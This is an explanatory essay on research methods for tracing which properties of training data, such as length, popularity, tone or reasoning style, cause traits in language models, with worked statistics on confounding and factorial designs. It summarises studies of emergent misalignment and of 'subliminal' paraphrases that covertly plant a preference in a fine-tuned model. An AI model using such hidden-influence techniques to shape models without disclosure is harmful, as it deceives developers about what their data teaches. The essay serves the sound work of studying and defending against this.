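# Disentangling which properties of training data cause a learned behavioural trait

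## The problem of correlated properties in training data

A language model's behaviour comes largely from its training text. Training on different text can produce a model that answers without working through the steps, or one that acts like a hostile character. Researchers who observe such a change struggle to establish what in the text caused it, because two bodies of text rarely differ in only one respect.

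In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training one copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct, an openly available model, on short, very popular posts from Twitter/X, and another copy on long posts with no likes, replies or shares. When prompted to think step by step on school science questions, the first copy got 57.2 per cent right and the second 72.1 per cent. Most of the first copy's wrong answers contained no reasoning. But the viral posts were both short and popular, and probably shallow too, since shorter posts in this corpus tended to score lower on a rating of semantic quality. Any of these properties, or several together, could have caused the difference.

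A developer who blames the trait on length will filter out short posts, but one who blames it on popularity will keep most of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tracing risky tendencies to their sources among its research priorities because it could help developers choose safer training data.

### Training in outline

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how poor a prediction was. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

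The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇ℓ(θ_old, z)

Here θ stands for the parameters, z for a training example, ℓ for the loss on it and η for the step size. In practice each step averages over a batch of examples. An example affects the model only through its gradient, which is why we can later use gradients to estimate how much the example contributed.

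Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large corpus. Developers first collect, clean and filter the raw text, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as partly manual work. Continual pretraining resumes the same next-token training on new text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set, usually prompts paired with the desired answers. Xing and colleagues used continual pretraining on about 1.2 million tokens of posts, then fine-tuning on 5,000 instruction examples so that a failure to follow instructions would not be mistaken for a failure to reason.

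A training run also has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, such as the order of the data and the starting values of any new parameters. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models, and how much they differ varies considerably. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs of small models to five existing ones and found training highly consistent across seeds, with a few outlier runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first compared training recipes on one run each, then repeated a recipe with only the seed changed. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that evaluations usually quote, so some of the differences it had reported between recipes were too small to be meaningful. The effect of a change in data therefore has to be clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

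### Traits and properties

A trait is a lasting tendency in a model's behaviour, such as skipping reasoning steps or giving hostile answers, so one answer cannot establish it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) measures harmful behaviour by collecting ten answers to each of 44 prompts and calculating the share that a second model judges misaligned. Many methods for tracing behaviour to data start from only the response to a single prompt, a limitation that *Concept Influence* (2026) aims to remove.

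A property is a feature of training text that can differ between examples, such as length, topic, correctness or tone. Popularity doesn't fit this definition well, because the platform records the number of likes, while the model trains on the words of the post. If popular posts change a model, they must do so through features of their wording that correlate with popularity. Xing and colleagues point out that a poorly written post can spread simply because its author is famous. "Popularity" in such a study stands for textual features that nobody has yet identified.

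Whole training sets have properties too. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a property as a set of datasets, such as all those that contain a given symbol exactly *N* times. With this definition, researchers can say precisely what an experiment changes. Replacing a training set that has 10 per cent short posts with one that has 60 per cent is a change of property in this sense, provided that nothing else about the set changes.

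### Three causal questions

Let *T*(*D*) be the strength of a trait after training on dataset *D*. The question "What in the data caused the trait?" can mean at least three things.

A researcher can ask what one example contributed, which is *T*(*D*) minus *T*(*D* without that example). This question needs more detail. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that data seen later in training has a larger influence, so an example's average contribution over reshuffled runs can differ from its contribution to one particular finished model. They criticise published work for often confusing the two. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, considers models that generate some of their own training data, as happens in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions. If one early experience carries less weight, the model acts differently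 afterwards and collects different data. The answer therefore depends on whether the later data is held fixed or allowed to change, and Rege constructs a case in which the two answers have opposite signs.

A subset's contribution is *T*(*D*) minus *T*(*D* without the subset). This can differ from the sum of its individual examples' contributions. If two posts teach the same thing, removing either one alone may leave *T* unchanged, while removing both changes it a lot.

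One can also ask what a property contributed with the others held fixed. This means comparing *T* for two datasets that differ only in one property, such as length, while topic, tone, correctness and the rest stay the same. Researchers who study how texts affect human readers have formalised this question. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) defines its quantity of interest as the effect of changing one perceived attribute of a document while its other attributes stay fixed. For training data, the reader is the model being trained, and the outcome is its later behaviour.

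Paulo and colleagues note that it is unclear which properties of the data drive emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. They then measure the contribution of examples and subsets. Every example in their main dataset was bad career advice, yet removing one selected fifth lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 45 to 40 per cent, and removing a different fifth raised it to almost 55. The examples therefore matter unequally, and their shared harmfulness alone cannot explain the difference. Length did not predict an example's influence well either, so the study left open which properties made some examples more influential than others.

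### Confounding

Two properties are confounded when they vary together in the data, so that their effects cannot be told apart. Suppose that a pool of 10,000 posts divides like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Popular | Unpopular | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Long | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |

One researcher suspects that post length causes the trait, and trains one model on the 5,000 short posts in a pool and another on the 5,000 long ones. A colleague suspects popularity, and trains models on the popular and unpopular halves of the same pool. The short and popular sets have 4,900 posts in common, and so do the long and unpopular sets. The two experiments are nearly the same, so both researchers will find nearly the same difference between their models, and each will count it as support for their own suspicion.

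Dropping the 200 awkward posts makes the problem worse, because it leaves only the two opposite cells. The main comparison of Xing and colleagues has this form, with posts of under 30 tokens and over 500 interactions in one cell and posts of over 100 tokens and no interactions in the other. Four explanations imply the following for a model trained on each cell alone, with the study's scores rounded to 57 and 72.

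| Explanation | Short, popular | Long, unpopular | Short, unpopular | Long, popular |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length does all the damage | 57 | 72 | 57 | 72 |
| Popularity does all the damage | 57 | 72 | 72 | 57 |
| Each does half | 57 | 72 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Only the combination does damage | 57 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

All four fit the two observed scores exactly. They differ only in the cells in the last two columns, which the comparison leaves out. Let *a* be the effect of shortness alone, *b* the effect of popularity alone, and *c* the extra effect when both are present. The comparison yields *a* + *b* + *c* = −15, one equation with three unknowns. Shortness might even lower the score by 20 points while popularity raises it by 5. More posts from the same two cells, or more seeds, would make the estimate of −15 more precise but would not separate *a*, *b* and *c*.

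Length and popularity are only weakly correlated in the corpus that Xing and colleagues drew on. The confounding came from their selection rule, which they chose to capture content that is both easy to consume and widely consumed. They also split the posts by one criterion at a time, which narrows the question. But posts with the missing combinations of length and popularity can be hard to find. About 2.84 per cent of the posts had more than 500 interactions, and 1.30 per cent had more than 100 tokens. If the two were independent, roughly 370 posts in a million would meet both criteria. Even at 200 tokens each, these would supply about 74,000 tokens, compared with 1.22 million in each of the study's training sets.

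Filling the cells for length and popularity would still not isolate the cause, because the two sets of posts differ in other ways. Negative sentiment averaged 0.175 in the viral set and 0.058 in the control set, and exact duplicates made up 5.1 per cent of the first and 14.1 per cent of the second. This is a general difficulty with text. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) addressed it for observational data, where nobody has assigned the properties by experiment. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates are significantly biased even when researchers generate the texts themselves, because the same words carry both the property under study and the properties that should stay fixed.

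Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, as Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found with artificial languages, where they controlled everything. They generated strings of symbols from hundreds of small random machines with 50 states each, trained neural networks on the strings, and looked at how the network's error on a chosen symbol varied with the number of times that symbol occurred in training. When they left the counts as they fell, error rose with the count up to about 250 occurrences and only then declined. When they forced the machines to produce an exact number of occurrences, error fell as the count rose. The results differed because machines that rarely produce the symbol on their own happen to be easier to learn, which looked like an effect of the count in the first analysis. Selecting datasets that already have a property is conditioning on it, while making datasets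 have it is intervening, and only intervening removed the influence of the machine.

### Two approaches

The direct way to separate correlated properties is to build training sets that vary them deliberately and train a model on each set. A researcher writes, edits or selects text so that one property changes while other named properties stay equal, or so that every combination of several properties occurs, and then measures the trait in each model. This requires a training run for each seed of each version, which is practical for fine-tuning or brief continual pretraining but mostly impractical for full pretraining of a large model. The result covers only the properties that the researcher thought to vary or hold equal.

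Influence estimation starts from a trained model and uses gradients to calculate how its behaviour would change if a given training example had more or less weight. *MAGIC* (2025) describes the aim as predicting how a model would behave if it had been trained on a different dataset, without doing the training. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the *MAGIC* method predicts the effect of changes to the training set almost perfectly, but it has to work backwards through the entire training run for each prediction of interest, so most applications use approximations that need less computation. These methods score individual examples, and linking the scores to a property takes further assumptions. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of such scores, requires that filtering can isolate the property and that specific examples carry it, rather than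 it emerging from many examples together. The first requirement is hard to meet in the pool of 10,000 posts, because a filter that removes the short posts also removes nearly all the popular ones. If the short, popular posts rank highest, the researcher still can't tell whether length or popularity caused the behaviour.

A correct answer to the property question would fill in the empty columns of the second table and also predict the effects of text from outside Twitter/X. If length is responsible, then text messages, headlines and customer-service notes that nobody ever shared should also make a model reason less, and long essays that went viral should not. If popularity is responsible, the viral essays should make a model reason less and the unshared short texts should not. Biderman and colleagues treat this kind of prediction as the first sign of understanding, followed by the ability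 to correct a training run in progress and then the ability to design one that produces the desired behaviour. They also warn that a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything. A prediction based on popularity, for example, could fail on a platform where posts spread mainly because of who wrote them. The like count there may no longer correlate with whatever feature of the wording affected the model, in which case a filter that worked on one site would remove the wrong posts on the next.

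## Ways to vary one property and hold the rest fixed

A matched contrast is a pair of training sets that differ in one property, such as length, while other named properties, such as popularity, stay equal. Every way of building such a pair also introduces some unintended difference between the sets.

The training procedure is easier to hold fixed than the text. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compares pairs of pretraining runs that differ in one row of one batch. Each pair had identical weights at step 199, just before the change, and training was deterministic afterwards, so the changed row must have caused any later difference. The effect decayed as training went on, so testing only the finished model would have missed it. However, replacing a row changes its topic, length and tone all at once, so even a perfectly controlled comparison can identify only which text caused the effect, not which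 property of that text.

To isolate a property, researchers can select existing texts, match them on measured features, edit them or generate new ones. Many studies combine several of these methods.

### Selecting existing texts

Selection uses a rule to pick two sets of real texts from a pool. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) compares five-star with one-star product reviews, and top-ranked comments with randomly chosen comments on the same post. The comment comparison controls better for other properties, because comments on the same post largely share a topic, while a five-star and a one-star review may describe different products.

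When a rule sorts texts into two groups, the groups also differ in whatever correlates with the rule. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the most negative texts also contain more typos and sloppier formatting, so comparing negative with positive texts also measures the effects of typos and formatting. *RATE* studies reward models, which score a language model's answers, but the same problem arises when the texts are training data.

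### Tokens, documents and updates

Selecting by length brings a further difficulty, which is arithmetical. The total number of tokens in a training set is the number of documents times their average length. If the lengths differ, the researcher can equalise the tokens or the documents, but not both. Suppose short texts have 30 tokens and long ones 300:

| | Equal tokens: short | Equal tokens: long | Equal documents: short | Equal documents: long |
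|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents | 40,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Tokens | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Updates, at 8 documents per batch | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Updates, at 16,384 tokens per batch | 73 | 73 | 7 | 73 |

The last row describes packing, in which the training software joins texts end to end and cuts the stream into blocks of equal size. If both sets contain the same number of tokens, packing also gives them the same number of updates, but the short set still has more boundaries between texts. A block of 2,048 tokens holds about 68 of the short texts or 7 of the long ones. The topic changes every 30 tokens in the short set, so a model trained on it could learn that earlier context is rarely useful. That lesson, rather than the wording of the short posts, could explain the trait.

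Showing the model 4,000 short texts ten times each would equalise both the tokens and the number of distinct documents, but the model might then memorise the short texts. Another option is to cut the long texts into 30-token pieces. The pieces match the short texts in length, number and boundaries while keeping the vocabulary of long-form writing, although many begin mid-sentence. If they reduced reasoning as much as real short posts did, the style of short posts could not be the main cause. No design can equalise the context, however, because tokens in shorter texts have less text before them on average. A token in a 30-token text has on average about 15 tokens before it, compared with about 150 in a 300-token text.

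Xing and colleagues equalised the tokens, so their short set must have held more than 40,000 posts and their long set fewer than 12,200.

In *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to detect gender bias in text, using either long or short examples that totalled about 11,550 tokens. Models trained on 171 long examples averaged 27.8 per cent accuracy, and those trained on 455 short ones averaged 29.4 per cent. The number of labels may explain this small difference, since each example carries one label and the short set had 2.7 times as many. The two sets also contained different texts.

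Matching the number of documents can leave an even larger imbalance in tokens. *Visual Compositional Tuning* (2025) compared 32,000 generated examples of questions about images with 32,000 from an existing dataset. The generated set contained 3.36 million tokens and the existing set 6.32 million, with answers averaging 1.7 and 21.7 tokens respectively. Fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the answers, and by that count the sets would differ almost thirteenfold.

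The safest course is to run the experiment twice, once with equal numbers of tokens and once with equal numbers of documents. If short texts reduce reasoning in both runs, neither a surplus of documents nor a shortage of tokens can explain both results.

### Matching and stratifying on measured features

For matching, the researcher measures each suspected confounder in every text in the pool and keeps only texts that have a counterpart with the same values. In the invented pool of 10,000 posts described earlier, pairing short posts with long posts of equal popularity gives 100 popular pairs and 100 unpopular pairs, which uses 400 posts and discards 9,600. Half of the 400 come from the rare combinations, and a long post that went viral may be unusual in other ways. The four equal groups could also be used in a factorial experiment, which crosses several properties.

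Stratifying is a coarser version of the same idea. The researcher divides the texts into bands by some feature and repeats the comparison within each band. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used it in *When Thinking Backfires* to check a finding about reasoning and safety. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini edit long worked solutions to school mathematics problems to make two sets. It added careless habits of reasoning to the target set, such as justifying a first guess instead of checking it, and removed such habits from the control set. They told it to keep the final answers unchanged in both.

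Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each set and measured the misalignment rate, the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge model rated as harmful. On average across the models, the rate rose by about 15 points after training on the target set and about 2 points after training on the control set. One small model showed no gap between the two sets.

The edits might have changed the grammar or vocabulary along with the reasoning. The researchers therefore split both sets by four features: parse depth (how deeply the clauses nest), the density of formal markers such as connectives, the share of long words, and word count. They then repeated the fine-tuning on the low and high subsets. The misalignment rates, in per cent, were:

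| Feature | Low: control | Low: target | Gap | High: control | High: target | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parse depth | 42.8 | 68.5 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 64.9 | 26.1 |
| Formal markers | 42.6 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 40.0 | 63.9 | 23.9 |
| Long words | 41.7 | 62.8 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 69.0 | 29.4 |
| Word count | 40.1 | 66.6 | 26.4 | 41.8 | 70.5 | 28.7 |

The paper describes the gap as roughly 30 to 40 points and the variation between low and high subsets as 1 to 2 points, but its own figures give gaps of 21 to 29 points and variation of up to 7. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, since the smallest gap is about three times the largest variation.

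Comparing solutions of similar wordiness did not remove most of the gap in harm between the target and control sets. It should have if the target set did more harm only because its solutions were wordier. Matching on each of the other three features separately did not remove most of the gap either. But two bands are coarse, so the target solutions could still be somewhat longer than the control solutions within each band. The check also covers only the features that the researchers measured. Their instructions for the target set asked for a "misbehavior style" and listed overconfidence and vague justification as examples, so the two sets probably differ in tone as well as in the care taken over the reasoning. And because all the texts are solutions to school mathematics problems, the word-count rows provide little evidence about the difference between a 30-token post and an essay.

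### Editing

Making one specified change to a text gives a pair with the same topic and most of the same wording. Edits made by simple rules change other properties the least. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pairing of pronouns with professions in training text causes gender bias. They took documents that mention professions for which a model showed bias, swapped the gender of the stereotypical pronouns and repeated part of the model's pretraining. The swaps changed between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent of the tokens, and the bias shrank in both models they tested. Even this edit has a side effect. The swaps were made without checking whom a pronoun referred to, so an article about a named man may now call him "she".

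*IndustryLLM* (2026) copied 200,000 industrial documents and replaced selected facts in the copies, such as model numbers and parameter values. Models trained on the two versions differed in which version of the facts they favoured. But nobody had verified that the versions matched apart from the edited facts, and the experiment used a single seed, so the paper does not attribute the difference to the edits alone.

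Tone and carefulness run through a whole text, and no simple rule can change them. Researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the text instead. The model generates each word from its own learned probabilities, so its habitual words and phrasings replace the author's even where the instruction didn't call for a change. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that paraphrasing altered style much more than content, and moved the style towards the paraphrasing model's own.

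This style is distinctive enough for software to recognise. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1 per cent of the time. It was still right 88.9 per cent of the time with punctuation and formatting removed and the words shuffled, so much of the signal is in the choice of words. Models also pick up the style in training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on text from Llama and another on text from Gemma, and a classifier could distinguish the two copies' answers 98.9 per cent of the time. A difference between a model trained on human text and one trained on rewritten text may therefore come partly from the rewriter's style.

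*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) isolates the vocabulary of language-model style by inserting words typical of language models into otherwise unchanged claims. The paper uses these claims to test models that check claims against evidence, but inserting the same words into training text could show whether vocabulary alone produces a trait.

### The control rewrite

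A more general test is the control rewrite, in which the same model rewrites the same texts but is told to change nothing of substance. The researcher then trains a separate model on each of three sets: the originals, the control rewrites and the target rewrites. Suppose these models give harmful answers 10, 18 and 25 per cent of the time, to use invented figures. The target rewrites add 15 points over the originals, but the control rewrites add 8, so rewriting itself accounts for 8 of the 15 points and the property for the other 7.

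Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used control rewrites to study hidden influence. They had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. In one condition they gave it no special instructions, and in the other they told it that it loved a certain animal. The researchers discarded paraphrases that mentioned the animal or strayed from the original meaning, then fine-tuned copies of the same model on 10,000 paraphrases from each condition.

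The copies trained on the dolphin-lover's paraphrases named dolphins as their favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often than the copies trained on neutral paraphrases. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for three other animals. When the original sentences disparaged dolphins, the effect was still 18.1 points. Neutral paraphrases of those sentences produced no significant increase, so frequent mentions of dolphins were not enough to cause the effect.

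A control rewrite cancels out only the effects that both rewrites share. Different instructions to the rewriter can create differences in the text that would not be found by a keyword search or a check of meaning. For example, if a researcher tells a model to rewrite text in a hostile tone, the result may differ from the control in more than its visible hostility.

It is unclear how widely this applies. Gisler and colleagues used the same model as both paraphraser and learner, and they describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such transmission to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. Paraphrasing with a model from a different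 family is the more cautious choice.

Yan and colleagues made that choice by having GPT-4o-mini edit the solutions and training other companies' models on them. Because GPT-4o-mini edited both sets, the style common to both also cancels out when they are compared. But the instructions for the control set were to remove faults and improve clarity where necessary, so the gap between the sets combines the harm from adding careless reasoning with any benefit from removing it. A third set of plainly paraphrased solutions would separate the two effects.

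Reber and colleagues propose rewriting a text twice and comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. To measure the effect of sentiment, for example, a model turns a negative review positive, then turns the result negative again. They tested the method on a property that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. In one example, a reward model gave the original review −7.6 and a rewrite starting with a consonant −5.6, so the vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points. But the rewriter had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the text again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave the correct effect of zero.

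The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, and that the effects of those changes add to the effect of the property without interacting with it. If a rewriter fixed typos only when making a text positive, the typo fixes would still bias the estimate. Reber and colleagues applied the method to the scores of finished models. For training data, the second assumption would have to hold for what a model learns over a whole training run, which they did not test.

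### Generating pairs from scratch

A generator can produce texts from a description alone, in whatever number the experiment requires. The description can specify combinations of properties that are rare in existing data, such as long texts with shallow content. A generator cannot produce popularity, because a like count comes from a platform and its users.

The weakness is that a model asked for one property also changes others that tend to accompany it, a bias Feldman and colleagues found in generated texts. A request for careless answers, for example, may also make them shorter and more casual. Extra instructions don't help much. When Sun and colleagues told four models to write at most 100 words, their classifier still identified which model wrote a text 93.0 per cent of the time, compared with 96.3 per cent without the instruction.

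Studies of harmful personas compare insecure with secure code in this way. Yan and colleagues used generated pairs to test whether reasoning, rather than the surface language of mathematics problems, made models less safe. They kept the story from each problem and had a model write a new question that needed no calculation. For example, a problem about how many clips Natalia sold became a question about what she sold, with the answer "clips". Training on the original problems raised the misalignment rate by 5.27 points on average, while training on the new questions changed it by −0.05.

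Six of the eight models in that average became slightly safer after training on the new questions, while the two from Mistral became less safe by 7.2 and 13.3 points. Training on the original problems had made those two less safe by 11.3 and 16.6 points, so most of the effect in them did not depend on reasoning. The new answers were also much shorter, typically one sentence instead of several lines of working, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of answer length.

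### Adding and removing documents during pretraining

Nadkarni and colleagues combine selection, matching and editing in a recipe for testing what particular documents do in pretraining. It requires a model whose developers have published the training data in order, along with saved copies from different stages, called checkpoints. They used two sizes of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The recipe has three steps:

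1. Choose test questions that show the behaviour, such as facts that the model first gets right at a certain checkpoint.
2. Find the documents in the preceding stretch of training data that seem relevant to those questions.
3. Replace or edit those documents, return to the earlier checkpoint and repeat the training on the changed data.

When the researchers replaced whole documents, they chose substitutes of equal length, and over 96 per cent had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals. They also measured accuracy on questions they had not targeted, which barely changed in the tests of simple facts. Repeating a run on identical data gave slightly different results because of noise in how the computation was spread across processors, so they trained the model three or five times per condition.

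The first tests were on simple facts, such as the capital of France. The researchers removed every document in the stretch that mentioned both names in a fact, for example "Paris" and "France". Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed between 30.7 and 66.5 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. The models had learned much of what they knew from something else, perhaps earlier data or documents that linked the names indirectly. Removing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning, but it also replaced between 28 and 53 per cent of all tokens in the stretch, which alters word frequencies and the mix of subjects too.

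Adding documents gave equally mixed results. For harder multiple-choice questions, the researchers searched for relevant documents with BM25, which ranks documents by shared words, and DPR, which compares numerical representations of meaning. They moved these documents to an earlier point in training to see whether the model would learn the answers sooner. In the smaller model, documents found by DPR raised accuracy by 0.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and lowered it by 1.6 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but both changes are within the variation between runs. In the larger model, documents found by BM25 raised accuracy on MMLU from 13.6 to 53.7 per cent.

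When the researchers had GPT-5 judge a sample of the matched documents, it found enough information to answer the question in only 10 to 61 per cent of them, depending on the test and the search method. Many of the added documents were on the right subject but did not contain the answer, so the failures do not show that training on a fact fails to teach it.

For the simple facts, they also replaced the matched documents with others that expressed the same kind of relation between different names, such as another country and its capital. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated substitutes, so general exposure to sentences about capitals did not make up for losing the documents that mentioned the specific pair.

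## Factorial experiments on training data

In a factorial design, researchers train models on data with different combinations of properties so that they can estimate each property's effect separately. For length and popularity, this means training on all four kinds of post, including the short unpopular and long popular ones that a comparison of short popular posts with long unpopular ones leaves out.

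### A two-by-two example

Suppose a researcher builds four sets of posts that match in everything except length and popularity, trains a model on each and tests the models on reasoning questions. The accuracies, in per cent, are invented:

| | Long | Short | Effect of shortness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unpopular | 75 | 70 | −5 |
| Popular | 65 | 50 | −15 |
| Effect of popularity | −10 | −20 | |

A property's main effect is the change in the trait when that property changes, averaged over all levels of the other properties. Shortness lowers accuracy by 5 points among unpopular posts and by 15 among popular ones, so its main effect is −10 points. Popularity lowers accuracy by 10 points among long posts and by 20 among short ones, so its main effect is −15 points.

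An interaction is the extent to which the effect of one property depends on the level of another. Here shortness does 10 points more damage when the posts are popular. The statistician Frank Yates defined the interaction as half of this difference, or −5, according to a history of the method by Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. The two effects of popularity, −20 and −10, give the same interaction. With this definition, adding the interaction to the average effect of shortness, −10, gives its effect among popular posts (−15), and subtracting it gives its effect among unpopular ones (−5). Some studies report the full difference of −10 instead, so interactions from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same convention.

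Now take only the opposite corners, short popular posts and long unpopular ones. Their difference is 50 − 75 = −25, which is exactly the sum of the two main effects. This holds for any four numbers. Write SP for the accuracy with short popular posts, LU for long unpopular ones, and SU and LP for the other two cells:

Main effect of shortness = ½[(SU − LU) + (SP − LP)]

Main effect of popularity = ½[(LP − LU) + (SP − SU)]

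When we add the two lines, SU and LP cancel and leave SP − LU, whatever the size of the interaction. If both of the other cells had been 75, so that only the combination did damage, the interaction and each main effect would be −12.5, and the main effects would still add up to −25. The fact that the main effects add up to the corner difference therefore does not show that the two properties act independently.

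The main effect gives popular and unpopular posts equal weight, so it is not always the number a developer needs. Almost all the posts in a real corpus may be unpopular, and the effect of shortness is then closer to −5 than to −10. Walwyn and colleagues describe a similar long dispute in medicine. Some trial designers use factorial experiments only when they expect no interaction, because they want the effect of each drug taken alone. Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, who founded the method, recommended it whether or not interactions were likely, and were interested in both the average effects and the interactions. Walwyn and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which effect they want before choosing the analysis.

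The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose popularity raises the rate of harmful answers from 2 to 4 per cent with long posts and from 10 to 20 per cent with short ones. The effects are 2 and 10 percentage points, which is a clear interaction, but popularity doubles the rate in both cases, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale.

### Regression and correlated properties

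The same analysis can be written as a regression. Let *x*₁ be +1 for short posts and −1 for long ones, and let *x*₂ be +1 for popular posts and −1 for unpopular ones. Then

*y* = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ + ε

where *y* is the measured accuracy and ε is the random variation between training runs. Going from −1 to +1 is a change of two units, so each coefficient is half the corresponding effect. In the example β₀ is 65, the average of the four cells, and the other coefficients are −5, −7.5 and −2.5. For short popular posts the equation gives 65 − 5 − 7.5 − 2.5 = 50. With more properties the equation gains a term for each property, each pair, each triple and so on:

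*y* = β₀ + Σ βᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + … + ε

For *k* properties this makes 2ᵏ coefficients, as many as there are cells.

A researcher could fit this equation without building any special datasets, by training models on existing collections of text that happen to differ in length and popularity. The trouble is that the two properties usually vary together, and then the estimates become imprecise. With two correlated predictors, the variance of each estimated coefficient grows by the variance inflation factor, which University of Wisconsin–Madison SSCC's *No Multicollinearity* gives in its general form. For a correlation of *r* it is

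1 / (1 − *r*²)

At *r* = 0.9 the variance is about 5.3 times as large as at *r* = 0. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.3 times as large, and the researcher needs 5.3 times as many training runs for the same precision.

This is because only runs in which one property is present without the other help to separate them. Suppose 100 training sets follow the pattern of the invented pool of posts, with 49 short and popular, 49 long and unpopular, one short and unpopular, and one long and popular. The correlation is 0.96 and the factor is 12.8, so these 100 runs separate the two main effects about as well as 8 runs spread evenly over the four cells. In the balanced design, the correlation is zero and the factor is 1. Walwyn and colleagues show that the balanced design also gives the same estimates of the main effects whether or not the equation includes the interaction. With correlated properties,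 leaving popularity out of the equation would attribute most of its effect to shortness.

More runs make estimates more precise but do not remove confounding with a property that nobody measured. For example, in one of the artificial languages that Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used, changing the share of hard strings also changed the strings' average length.

### How many training runs

The experimental unit is the training run, so testing one model on thousands of questions does not replace training several models. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computer science, illustrates the general error with network simulations, where a million data packets from one simulated run are one experimental unit observed a million times. A model that answers 1,000 questions with 75 per cent accuracy has a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points,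 and 100,000 questions would reduce this to 0.14. Neither figure includes the variation between seeds. Testing more checkpoints from the same run doesn't replace training more models either, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats all checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements of that run.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of the same recipe using different seeds had accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

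In a two-by-two design with *n* runs per cell, each main effect compares 2*n* runs with the other 2*n*. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of a main effect is σ/√*n*, and so is that of the interaction in Yates's convention. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives the following smallest detectable effects, in points:

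| Runs per cell | Total runs | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4.4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 32 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 64 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

With σ at 4.4, two runs per cell would be enough to detect the main effects of −10 and −15 in the invented example. Detecting the interaction of −5 would take seven runs per cell, or 28 in total. Detecting the effect of −5 that shortness has among unpopular posts alone would take 13 runs per cell, because this comparison uses only half the data. The table also assumes σ is known. If researchers have to estimate it from a handful of runs, effects must be somewhat larger to be detected.

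A factorial design needs fewer runs than testing one property at a time for the same precision. With eight runs, a two-by-two design estimates each main effect by comparing four runs with the other four. To match that precision, a researcher who compared short posts and popular posts separately with a shared baseline would need four runs in each of three cells, 12 in all, and could not estimate the interaction.

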